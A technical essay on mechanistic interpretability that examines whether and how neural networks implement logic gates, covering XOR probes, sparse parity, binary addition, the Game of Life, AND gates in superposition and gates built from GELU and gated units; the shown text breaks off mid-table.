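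This result is a problem for probes trained to detect x. If y is always 0 in the training data, x and x XOR y are identical there, so a probe may learn a mixture of the two. When y is 1, x XOR y is the opposite of x, so the XOR part of the mixture pushes the probe towards the wrong answer. Yet probes often work on new kinds of data, and the post only partly explains why.

The replies offered several explanations. One was that features interfere when a network computes many of them on shared components, so the network represents x slightly differently when y is on, and a probe can use any consistent difference. Another was that the model computes many combinations early because some may be useful later. The evidence from other models was mixed. One commenter, working with a different model and dataset, got over 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR. In the small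 model Pythia-70m, a probe beat 75% only in the last layer and at step 16,000 of training.

The interaction score shows why interference could be enough. Let h be the output of ReLU(x + y − 0.3), which is mostly a count. On bits,

x XOR y = 5.67x + 5.67y − 6.67h

to two decimal places. Nobody would call this unit an XOR gate, but a probe that can also read x and y can get XOR from it. Any unit with a nonzero score I allows the same trick, with a weight of −2/I on the unit. The smaller the score, the larger the weight, and the more the probe amplifies noise.

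Newgas finds the same pattern in the network that computes ANDs. Its four groups of units also give XOR, as 6.67(B1 + B2) − 13.33C, whereas computing x from them needs weights no larger than 4. (Newgas's published formula for the first input gives the second, but swapping B1 and B2 corrects it without changing the size of the weights.) Probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, which would favour x over the XOR. That may be why probes often still work when y changes.

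I find interference the most convincing explanation, though the test with shuffled weights shows that random mixing alone isn't enough in LLaMA. Either way, the probes show only that XOR is readable. To show that the model uses it, someone would have to change the XOR signal without changing x or y, and see the model's answers change.

### What would refute a proposed gate

Before testing a gate, it helps to decide which results would rule it out. Four would count against the claim that a unit computes x AND y and that the network uses the result:

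- **Wrong levels.** After rescaling, one of the three rows that should be 0 has a mean too high for the next layer to ignore, as with the 0.41 of ReLU(x + y − 0.3).
- **A third input.** The output varies widely within a row, and another feature accounts for the variation.
- **No response.** With y at 1, changing x from 1 to 0 leaves the unit's output where it was.
- **No use.** Forcing the unit's output to the wrong value has no effect on later layers, even after disabling any backups.

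Weaker tests are too easy to pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched for every part of it that could compute XOR by itself and found 85. They then listed the logic gates that each part's neurons could represent, accepting a gate if any cut-off separated the outputs that should be 0 from those that should be 1. Each part had 535.8 possible interpretations on average. Under this rule, ReLU(x + y − 0.3) is an OR gate with a cut-off between 0 and 0.7, and an AND gate with a cut-off between 0.7 and 1.7. Requiring outputs near 0 and 1 would exclude both interpretations.

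Interventions alone are also inconclusive. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons where swapping values between runs had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the networks in their larger trained set had exactly one such match. Measuring levels, intervening and checking later layers each rule out some false readings, so a claim that has passed only one of these tests is still weak.

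Even if a gate passes every test, the results apply only to the weights tested, so the tests have to be run again after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B during fine-tuning. The important connections moved, even for a task on which the model was already more than 85% accurate, and they moved more in attention layers than in feedforward layers.

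## What small networks trained on logical tasks learn

Small networks trained on logical tasks are a good place to look for gates because researchers know which function the network should compute and can often test it on every input. But a network that adds binary numbers perfectly may use gates, a circuit with other intermediate values, or a method with no counterpart in digital logic. Experiments have found clear cases of the third, while most of the evidence for gates is indirect.

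### Why training has no preference for gates

Suppose a network has to compute x AND y, and its readout takes x and y directly along with the output h of one ReLU unit. Let h = ReLU(x + y − b), with b above 0 and at most 1. On bits, h equals (1 − b)(x + y) + b·xy, so the readout can recover AND as

(h − (1 − b)(x + y)) / b

Every such b gives a network with zero error, so gradient descent can stop at any of them, but the unit is an AND gate only when b = 1. With b = 0.5, the unit outputs 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the readout 2h − x − y still gives 0, 0, 0 and 1.

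Something other than the error has to favour the gate. In this example weight decay does, because when the unit is scaled to minimise the sum of all squared weights and biases, that sum is 3.46 for b = 1 and 8 for b = 0.5. The task and the architecture can also favour discrete values.

### How many units sparse parity needs

In the sparse parity task, the label is the parity of a few bits hidden among many irrelevant ones. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units on the parity of three bits out of 40. They used 1,000 examples and repeated the training five times. Each network soon fitted its training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

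To find which units mattered, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights and kept the smallest set that left every prediction unchanged. This set shrank by orders of magnitude at the jump, which they attribute to weight decay. The final sets had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units.

The eight units could be implementing the truth-table construction for three bits, which uses one AND gate per row. Merrill and colleagues also construct a similar network with six units, and speculate that training finds variants of these two constructions. They show that four units would be enough if the network counted the bits instead.

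The number of units is weak evidence for AND gates, because eight units that aren't gates can also compute parity. The study encodes bits as −1 and +1, so the unit for the row (1, 1, 1) can be ReLU(x + y + z − 1), which outputs 2 when all three bits match its row and 0 otherwise. Eight such units, one per row, compute parity with readout weights of ½ or −½ according to the parity of their rows. The network still computes parity if every bias is changed from −1 to +1 and the readout weights are reversed in sign. Each unit then outputs 4 when all three bits match its row, 2 when two match, and 0 otherwise. For any input, one unit matches in all three bits, and three units, whose rows have the opposite parity, match in two. When the input's parity is +1, the reversed weights therefore give −½ × 4 + ½ × 3 × 2 = +1. When it is −1, the signs swap and the output is −1.

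The second network has the same number of units as the first and weights of the same size, so weight decay doesn't favour either. Inspecting the weights would distinguish the candidates. AND gates have negative biases, and the graded units have positive ones. In a network that counts, the weights on the three bits are in the same proportions for every unit that depends on the input, up to an overall sign. Merrill and colleagues instead base their interpretation on the number of units.

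Later work still uses sparse parity and has made the theory more precise. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) includes a construction that computes the parity of k bits with k + 1 threshold units, each of which takes the sum of the relevant bits as input. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses the task to study whether a network forms a circuit for the rule or only fits its training sample.

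Growing a network one unit at a time is another way to keep it small. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) did this with ReLU units on pointer value retrieval, a task in which some input bits specify which of the others determine the answer. The network ended with 31 units in its first layer and 13 in its second. Its first-layer weights on the 16 data bits were sparse, with the large ones close together in each row. This pattern would suit conditional copying, but sparse weights alone don't establish that a unit acts as a switch.

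### Addition with and without carries

Two studies trained networks to add binary numbers and found different methods, largely because the networks received the bits in different ways.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, used recurrent networks, which read one position of the two numbers at a time and carry a list of values, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Layers of ReLU units compute each new state. The method, called MIPS, turns such a network into a Python program:

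1. Search for the smallest network that reaches 100% accuracy on test data.
2. Rewrite the weights in a simpler equivalent form, and round any weight within 0.01 of an integer.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label the clusters with bits or integers.
4. Find a short formula for each new state and each output.

For binary addition, about 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which represented two bits, the current output and the carry. The resulting program is a ripple-carry adder that computes each output bit with XOR.

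The labels don't depend on the hidden values being 0 and 1. For example, subtracting 0.2 from 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 and then dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5. The clusters for two bits sometimes formed a parallelogram and sometimes a less regular shape. In a parallelogram, switching one bit moves the hidden state by the same amount whatever the other bit is, so every value in the state has an interaction score of 0.

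MIPS can extract a program containing an XOR from a network that has no XOR gate, because it treats the layers between two hidden states as a lookup table and searches for a short formula that fits it. It also tries every way of assigning bit strings to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The extracted program is therefore evidence of discrete states and a known rule for moving between them, but it provides little evidence about individual ReLU units. Michaud and colleagues also used a program verifier to prove that the extracted Python adder is correct for all binary numbers. The proof applies to the network only as long as its hidden states stay in their clusters.

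MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks chosen from those the networks had learned perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, the language model used for comparison, solved 30, though language models have improved greatly since then. MIPS failed on the majority tasks, where the network reports the most frequent number so far, because the networks stored information in continuous variables and there were no clusters to label.

In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, Primozic (2023) trained a network to take all 16 bits of two bytes at once and output the eight bits of their sum. The network had layers of 12, 10 and 8 units and 422 parameters. The weights in the first layer roughly doubled from one bit to the next, whereas Primozic had expected to find an adder circuit made of gates. One unit had weights of about −0.03, −0.06, −0.11, −0.25, −0.47 and −1 on six successive bits of the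 first byte, nearly the same weights on the second byte, and 0 on the remaining bits.

These weights rebuild the two numbers from their bits and add them in a single weighted sum, much as a digital-to-analogue converter turns bits into a voltage. The activation function, which Primozic designed to compute any two-input gate in one unit, looks like one period of a flattened sine wave. It turns the sum into waves of various periods, such as 4, 8 and 32. Each binary digit also alternates with a fixed period as a number increases, so later layers only have to combine the waves and push the results towards −1 or +1, without passing a carry from one position to the next.

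Primozic inferred this from the weights and from plots of the units' outputs. A network retrained with an ordinary sine function reached much the same solution, which supports the account. Primozic repeatedly rounded weights during training, so the round weights are weaker evidence, but the doubling also appears in weights that were never rounded. The accuracy check covered 32,385 pairs of numbers. Primozic describes these as all the possible combinations, but two bytes can form 65,536 pairs.

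The result doesn't transfer directly to ReLU networks, because a ReLU unit has a single bend and waves like these take many units or several layers. But it shows that training can arrive at a method without logic gates even when the activation function was designed for them. In the recurrent networks, the order of the input favoured using a carry, because after each position the rest of the addition depends on the earlier digits only through the carry bit. Primozic's network received every bit at once, so it didn't need to store anything between steps. In a later project, *Growing Sparse Computational Graphs with RNNs*, Primozic reverse engineered sparse recurrent networks trained on logic problems.

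Periodic methods also appear when networks learn to add modulo a fixed number. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines transformers and fully connected networks, and argues that they all use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. The networks' neurons respond to approximate cosets, which are sets of roughly evenly spaced numbers. Earlier studies had taken differences between the neurons of such networks as evidence of different algorithms.

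### The Game of Life

For Conway's Game of Life, a hand-built solution exists that training rarely finds. The game runs on a grid of cells, each alive (1) or dead (0). A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, give weights that compute this rule with three ReLU units, applied to every cell in the same way. If c is the cell and n the number of live neighbours, the units are

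h₁ = ReLU(n + 0.1c − 3)
h₂ = ReLU(n + c − 2)
output = ReLU(h₂ − 10h₁)

| c | n | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |

The output is always exactly 0 or 1, though neither h₁ nor h₂ is a gate. The weight of 0.1 lets the network subtract 1 when a live cell has three neighbours, because h₂ is then 2. The network has 25 parameters, including two for a final sigmoid.

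Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of this size from random weights, and three of them learned the rule. With three times as many units in each hidden layer, more than half succeeded. The smallest network's success rate also rose to 14% when 35% of the cells in the training boards were alive. Springer and Kenyon linked the difficulty of training small networks to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that large networks learn well because some small part of them happens to start with suitable weights.

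In a later study that also kept the network small, *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) tuned the learning rate for ten training algorithms and ran each 100 times. Depending on the algorithm, 3% to 24% of the ReLU networks learned the rule from random boards, and 6% to 29% learned it from a single board designed to contain the important patterns. When they replaced ReLU in the first layer with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, up to 99% succeeded.

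Their hand-set tanh solution also shows that a network can score 100% without computing an exact gate. It outputs 1.06 or 1.15 for cells that should be alive and 0.08 for some that should be dead, but rounding gives the right answer every time.

*It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* (Ahmed and Davis, 2026) compared activation functions in the smallest network, with 16 runs for most of them. ReLU never succeeded, which is consistent with the earlier result, since a success rate of 3 in 64 would give no successes in 16 runs about 46% of the time. SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, succeeded in 15 runs, and a quadratic function with trainable coefficients succeeded in all 128. Tanh failed every time, unlike in the 2024 study, but the networks had a different final layer and the learning rate was fixed.

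The quadratic has an advantage here because one squaring unit followed by a threshold can compute the rule. Let t = n + c/2. Then t is 2.5, 3 or 3.5 for every cell that will be alive, and at most 2 or at least 4 for every other cell. So (t − 3)² is at most 0.25 for cells that will be alive and at least 1 for the rest. Ahmed and Davis measured success and plotted the paths that training took through the space of weights, so it is unclear whether their networks found this solution.

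A likely reason for ReLU's difficulty is that its output is flat for negative totals. Small changes to the weights don't affect the output there, so they provide no information about how to improve the weights during training. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small slope instead of replacing them with 0, succeeded in 4 of 16 runs. With a fixed slope of 0.25, the success rate was 59%. All these networks had the same number of parameters, so size can't be the whole explanation.

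### Compiled circuits against trained networks

Ghoukasian and Kratsios compared their compiled networks with ReLU networks of the same depth and width trained with the Adam optimizer. Each target was a random truth table that depended on only a few of the input bits. Both methods used the same sample of rows.

Their method learns a Boolean formula, then turns it into weights. It estimates each bit's influence, meaning how often flipping the bit changes the answer, from pairs of sampled rows that differ only in that bit. It keeps the most influential bits, up to a fixed limit, and takes a majority vote among rows that agree on them. ESPRESSO, a standard logic minimiser, then finds a short formula for the result. The method repeats these steps on the remaining errors, for up to 20 stages, and combines the formulas with XOR.

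| Configuration | Relevant bits | Rows seen | Bits per stage | Compiled | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 12 | 1,000 | 6 | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 6 of 12 | 1,000 | 4 | 84.8% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 8 of 15 | 4,000 | 6 | 83.8% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 8 of 20 | 4,000 | 6 | 76.3% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 8 of 23 | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7% | 93.2% |
| 6 | 8 of 12 | 500 | 6 | 79.8% | 72.1% |
| 7 | 8 of 15 | 500 | 6 | 69.1% | 62.5% |
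| 8 | 8 of 15 | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 9 | 15 of 20 | 32,768 | 10 | 60.6% | 57.7% |
| 10 | 8 of 20 | all | 6 | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 10 of 21 | all | 8 | 90.4% | 100.0% |

The accuracies are averages over 20 runs. In the last two configurations, both methods were given the complete truth table, so their accuracies there measure how well they reproduce the table, not how well they generalise.

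Training gives higher accuracy than compiling when data are plentiful, but lower accuracy when data are scarce. Cutting the data from 1,000 rows to 500, with all else equal (configurations 1 and 6), lowers the trained network's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the compiled network's by 4. The compiled method breaks down in configuration 5, where 4,000 rows out of 8.4 million provide, on average, fewer than one pair of rows for estimating each bit's influence.

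The largest win for compiling, in configuration 8, depends on setting the limit per stage to eight bits, the number of relevant bits, which someone facing an unknown function wouldn't know. Once the method has found those eight bits, 1,000 rows cover all but about 2% of their 256 combinations. Guessing the rest would be right half the time, giving an overall accuracy of about 99%. With a limit of six bits, in configuration 3, the method reaches only 83.8% accuracy with four times as many rows.

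In configuration 3, the trained networks were trained on 4,000 rows and reproduced all 32,768. The comparison measures only accuracy and running time, so it doesn't show whether these networks contain gates. The compiled networks contain gates by construction. Someone choosing between the two methods may have to accept lower accuracy to get a readable circuit.

### Whether hand-set gates survive further training

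Ordinary training could also start from a compiled network. Bates lists as open questions how much the weights of a compiled Turing machine can change before it fails, and whether fine-tuning would replace the general construction with shortcuts.

The loss function, which measures error during training, affects the weights a network learns even when the task stays the same. With squared error and no weight decay, training doesn't change an exact solution because there is no error left to reduce. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as a correct output grows more extreme, so it favors larger weights even in a circuit that already gives the right answers, and the gate outputs can drift away from 0 and 1.

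Springer and Kenyon took a minimal-size network that had learned the Game of Life rule, changed its weights and retrained it. They did this 128 times for each kind of change. Small random changes did little harm, but reversing the sign of one randomly chosen weight made about 90% of the runs fail. Reversing one sign in the same network's initial weights made only about 20% fail. Although the experiment used trained weights rather than hand-set ones, it suggests that a minimal circuit can survive small disturbances but that training struggles to repair it once a sign is wrong. A designer who needs the gates to stay exact can hold their weights fixed during training, as in *Compiling to linear neurons*.

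## Many AND gates on shared neurons

Most of the gates so far have had their own units, but a network that needs many gates may not have enough units for that. For example, 1,000 input bits form 499,500 pairs, and each pair would then need its own AND unit. If only a few bits are ever on at once, the gates can share units, so a much smaller hidden layer can make the AND of every pair readable.

### An example with eight bits

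Eight bits, a to h, form 28 pairs. It is possible to choose 14 groups of four bits so that every pair lies in exactly three groups and every three bits lie together in exactly one. Each group gets one unit, which adds its four bits and subtracts 1. The bits a and b are together in the groups abcd, abef and abgh, and the average output of those three units is the reading for a AND b:

| Bits on | ReLU(a + b + c + d − 1) | ReLU(a + b + e + f − 1) | ReLU(a + b + g + h − 1) | Average |
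|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| c, d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| a, c, e | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

When a and c are on, the unit for abcd outputs 1 even though b is off. A readout that used only this unit would wrongly report a AND b. Averaging over three units cuts the false reading to a third, because c is in only one of the three groups that contain a and b. With at most two bits on, no false reading exceeds a third, so a cut-off of 0.5 gives all 28 ANDs correctly from 14 units. With three bits on, this cut-off can fail, as the last row shows.

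This sharing is a case of superposition. A network often represents a feature (a property of the input) as a direction, meaning a pattern of outputs across many units. A layer of n units has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and a readout for one feature picks up a little of the others. This interference is small when few features are on at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, distinguishes storing features in this way from computing new ones. None of the 28 ANDs is present in the input, so the 14 units have to compute them, which is harder than storing existing features.

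A unit that responds to several unrelated features is not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of perpendicular directions produces such units even when there are enough dimensions for every feature.

### Random groups

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, choose the groups at random instead of carefully. Each unit has a bias of −1 and reads each bit with probability p, using a weight of 1. The reading for a pair is again the average over the units that read both bits.

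Suppose 10,000 units each read about a tenth of 1,000 bits, which gives about one unit for every 50 pairs of bits. About 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 units read both bits of any given pair x and y, and about 10 of those also read any given third bit z. If x and z are on and y is off, those 10 units output 1 and the other 90 output 0, so the average over the 100 units, which is the reading for x AND y, is about 0.1. If z and another bit are on while x and y are off, about one of the 100 units responds and the reading is about 0.01.

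The typical false reading from one interfering bit equals p, so halving the error means halving p. Each pair of bits then shares a quarter as many units, and the layer needs four times as many units to restore the original overlap. The width therefore grows as 1/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed. Interference from several bits adds up, so in this example the reading for x AND y is about 0.5 when x and five other bits are on but y is off.

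By chance, some pairs will share too few units, or share too many of them with a third bit. Hänni and colleagues require every reading to be within ε of the right answer on every input with at most s bits on. For fixed s, they prove that a width of order log⁸ m/ε² is enough for m bits. This is far smaller than the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2, only when m is very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features the factor log⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, using base-2 logarithms. With ε = 0.1 and a leading constant of 1, the bound is 2.5 × 10¹² units, five times the number of pairs.

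The bound may be much larger than necessary. The largest error term in the proof sketch is of order log² m/√d for d units, so keeping the error to ε would take only about log⁴ m/ε² units, or about 16 million in the same example. Either way, the theorem shows how the width grows but doesn't give a usable estimate of the size of a real layer.

The same method handles ANDs of k bits if the bias is 1 − k, as in the conjunction rule. It also works when the input bits are in superposition. A weighted sum of the inputs then estimates each bit, and the units' weights can absorb these sums. Errors in the estimates raise the required width to about √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

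### ANDs in a layer that nobody trained

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide layer with random weights and no biases already makes every pairwise AND readable. Take weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a pair x and y, sort the units by whether their two weights have the same sign or opposite signs, and compare the average outputs when all other bits are off:

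| x | y | Same sign | Opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Multiplying the difference by 2.14 gives x AND y. When both bits are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel, and ReLU turns this into a difference in the averages. Other active bits add noise, which shrinks as the layer gets wider. They also reduce the 0.47 difference, so the right multiplier depends on how many bits are on.

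A probe can therefore find the AND of any two features in a layer that has learned nothing about them. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this explains the XORs that probes read from language models, but the earlier test with shuffled weights shows that it can't be the whole explanation.

### Computing only the pairs a network needs

A network would normally need only some particular ANDs. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study the problem of computing the ANDs of any given list of m′ pairs, with both the inputs and the outputs in superposition.

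Their lower bound comes from counting the m′! different orders in which the ANDs of m′ pairs can appear. The weights have to specify which order the network produces, which takes about 18.5 million bits for a million ANDs. A single square matrix of 8-bit weights needs at least 1,520 rows to hold that many. In general, with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the width must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). A layer can represent m′ sparse features with much less width, of order log m′.

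Hänni and colleagues' layer is narrower than this bound seems to allow. Shi and colleagues explain that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every possible list, whereas computing all pairs is one fixed task, so no list has to be specified. Much of the network's size is also in the readouts. In the example with 1,000 bits, 499,500 readouts with about 100 weights each add up to about 50 million weights, which are not included in the count of 10,000 units.

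Adler and Shavit come close to their bound with a network whose width is of order √m′ log m′. For inputs that take part in few ANDs, they give each AND its own random set of units, which they call an output channel, and connect both of its inputs to that set. A small version with three ANDs and six units, where + marks a weight of 1 and every bias is −1, looks like this:

| Unit | a | b | c | d | e | f |
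|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | | | + | + |
| 2 | + | + | | | | |
| 3 | + | + | + | + | | |
| 4 | | | + | + | | |
| 5 | | | + | + | + | + |
| 6 | | | | | + | + |

The average of units 1, 2 and 3 gives a AND b. If a and e are on but b is off, unit 1 outputs 1 and the average is 0.33 instead of 0. Using six units for three ANDs saves no units, but with a long list of ANDs the channels overlap much more and the network needs far fewer units than ANDs.

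An input that takes part in many ANDs would be in so many channels that it would interfere with everything. Adler and Shavit instead give each such input a fixed random set of units, as Hänni and colleagues do, and read the AND of two inputs from the units they share. Pairs that combine one of these inputs with one that takes part in few ANDs need a third method. The basic construction allows only two inputs to be on at once. Allowing v inputs to be on multiplies the width by a factor of order v·2ᵛ·log m, where v·2ᵛ is 10,240 for v = 10.

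### Cleaning up between layers

A reading of 0.33 does no harm if a cut-off follows immediately. If the next layer instead uses the reading as an input, the errors of the two layers combine, and over many layers they can grow exponentially.

Adler and Shavit remove the errors with a rounding step in two layers. It replaces each value x with

1 − ReLU(1 − 2y), where y = ReLU(x − ¼).

This is a clamp like the one used earlier for gates, with different limits, although they describe it as rounding everything below ½ to 0 and everything else to 1. It returns exactly 0 up to ¼ and exactly 1 from ¾ upwards, but turns 0.4 into 0.3. The clamp is good enough because their construction keeps unwanted values below ¼ and makes every value that should be 1 at least 1. Each stage therefore passes on exact bits, and any number of stages can follow one another. The random channels might overlap too much,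 so the designer tests every pair of active inputs once and draws new channels if any test fails.

The step has to act on the units themselves because there are too few units to hold each feature separately. The step works because each feature's pattern consists of 0s and 1s.

Hänni and colleagues instead alternate AND layers with correction layers that shrink the errors without removing them. They state that a network of width about m^(2/3)·s², ignoring logarithmic factors, can then imitate a circuit with m gates per layer on almost all permitted inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for this as a proof sketch. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a network of width d can support circuits of width about d^1.5 if it shrinks the errors, and close to d² if it thresholds after each stage. For 10,000 units, that is a million gates per layer compared with a hundred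 million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Both approaches need readings close to 0 or 1, not just on the right side of a cut-off. Hänni and colleagues also claim that if a cut-off barely separates two features, there may be no ReLU layer from which any cut-off can separate their AND, but their example doesn't support this. Its two features are "u is positive" and "v is positive", for numbers u and v between −1 and 1. Both are true exactly when the smaller of u and v is positive, and three units compute the smaller number as ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) − ReLU(u − v). The obstacle is that this number can be arbitrarily close to 0, and no ReLU network can turn all such values into correct readings close to 0 or 1.

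### What training finds

Newgas trained a network with 1,000 hidden units to compute the AND of every pair of its 100 input bits, which makes 4,950 pairs. Exactly three bits were on in each example, so only three of the ANDs were true, and a network that always answered 0 would be right 99.94% of the time. To discourage that solution, Newgas gave equal total weight to pairs with neither, one or both bits on.

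The trained network also shared units, but each unit had a nonzero weight on every bit, whereas units in the constructions ignore most bits. About three quarters of each trained unit's weights had the positive value and the rest had the negative one, which produces the four groups of units described earlier. With fewer units, training found the same kind of circuit with more noise. It also found this kind of circuit when there were enough units to give every pair its own exact gate.

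Newgas explains this by estimating the variance of the readings, which is of order s²/d in the trained circuit and s/(√d log² m) in the sparse one. This favours the trained circuit when s is below √d/log² m. At the size trained, that limit is about 1.5 with natural logarithms, and three bits were on, so the estimate can't explain the result by itself. It also leaves out the fact that interference in the sparse circuit always pushes a reading up, and adding more units with the same p would not average this error away. Weight decay is probably another reason, because it penalises many small weights less than a few large ones.

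Training did not always produce this circuit. With ten or more bits on, and no more units than input bits, the network tended to output about 0.4(x + y), a scaled sum rather than an AND. In other runs the first layer stayed at its random starting weights and the network relied on the readouts. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values, the trained readouts looked much the same, and the two-valued weights improved on the random ones' error only by a constant factor. Much of what the network uses is therefore available without training the hidden layer.

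In a related series of experiments, a network with 50 hidden units has to output ReLU(f) for each of 100 sparse inputs f. According to Shi and colleagues, the first of these networks did better than one that serves 50 inputs and ignores the rest, but a follow-up traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of inputs in the target. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) removed the mixing and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. This change favours sharing the units among all the inputs, whereas squared error favours dropping half of them. For example, errors of 0 and 1 on two inputs have a smaller sum of squares than errors of 0.8 and 0.8 (1 against 1.28), but a larger sum of fourth powers (1 against 0.82).

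With the new loss, each input used 5 to 7 units and each unit served 10 to 12 inputs. Moving one input's pattern of activity onto another input's units made the network output the second input in every pair tested. This is good evidence that the choice of units encodes the input's identity. The sparse code resembles the random groups of Hänni and colleagues, but the paper calls the match "suggestive rather than exact" because the task uses continuous values and has no ANDs.

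*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, by Adler, Shavit and others, provides the closest match to a theoretical construction. It trains small networks on formulas made of two-input ANDs and finds output channels in the signs of the first-layer weights. The six-unit table above shows how to read these channels. Row 1 alone shows only that unit 1 responds to at least two of a, b, e and f. But columns a and b both have a + in the same three rows, while columns a and e share a + in only one row, so the formula contains a AND b but not a AND e.

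These results depend heavily on the task, the loss and how many bits are on. Shi and colleagues conclude that there is no existing guarantee of when training will find such a circuit.

### Testing readouts instead of units

When AND gates share neurons, the weights of one unit no longer correspond to a single gate. For example, ReLU(a + b + c + d − 1) fails the test for an exact gate because it outputs 3 when all four bits are on. Discarding it for that reason would be a mistake, since it helps to compute six ANDs.

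As with Newgas's four groups, the truth table has to come from a weighted sum of units, with the other bits varying as they do in normal use. In the eight-bit example, the reading for a AND b has an interaction score of 1 when the other six bits are off, but the score falls to 0.67 when c is on and to 0.33 when c and e are both on. Measuring with the other bits off therefore overstates how well the gate works.

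Passing this test is weak evidence, because a random layer can pass it too. A fair comparison is to fit the same kind of readout to an untrained layer of the same width and check whether the trained layer does better. It also helps to start from the next layer's weights, since those define the readouts the network itself computes. A later unit with a weight of ⅓ on each of the units for abcd, abef and abgh is much better evidence for a AND b than a probe fitted afterwards.

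Interventions also have to cover several units at once, because someone who removed the units one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Removing the unit for abcd lowers six of the true readings from 1 to 0.67, which is still above the cut-off of 0.5, so all 28 answers stay correct when at most two bits are on. The same holds for each of the other 13 units.

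## Evidence from language models

The study that sorted connections in GPT-2 into AND, OR and ADDER gates worked with attention heads and whole feedforward blocks, not single neurons. One difficulty in looking for gates in single neurons is that many language models don't use ReLU. GPT-2, GPT-J and the Pythia models use GELU, a smooth function, and the Llama and Qwen models use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums.

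### Gates without ReLU

GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a normally distributed number, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. The result is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. In between it dips below zero, to about −0.17. Replacing ReLU with GELU in the AND unit gives:

| x + y − 1 | ReLU | GELU | GELU, input tripled and output divided by 3 |
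|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| Interaction score | 1 | 0.68 | 0.997 |

No single GELU unit is an exact AND gate. GELU returns 0 only when the weighted sum of the inputs plus the bias is exactly 0, so getting 0 in three rows of the truth table would force the bias and both weights to be 0. Larger weights can bring the unit arbitrarily close to AND. The scale of the weights doesn't matter in a ReLU unit, but it determines how sharp a GELU gate is, so a reader should not divide out the scale before judging a GELU unit.

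A later layer can also remove the error, so a model can compute exact logic without exact gates. Residual connections carry x and y past the unit, which lets the later layer combine them with the unit's output. If h is the output in the GELU column, 1.465h − 0.232(x + y) + 0.232 equals x AND y on bits, up to rounding.

A gated unit is a soft conditional copy. In the Llama and Qwen models it computes SiLU(g) × u, where g and u are two weighted sums of the same inputs and SiLU(g) is g divided by 1 + e⁻ᵍ. SiLU(0) is 0 and SiLU(1) is 0.731, so if u is the value v and g is the control bit c, an output weight of 1.368 makes the unit return v when c is 1 and 0 when c is 0. Unlike the ReLU switch, the unit needs no upper limit on v. If v is also a bit, the unit computes an exact AND.

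The copy is soft because a control signal between 0 and 1 lets part of v through. Here are the shares for two choices of g, the second with an output weight of 0.1:

| c | g = c | g = 20c − 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −0.005% |
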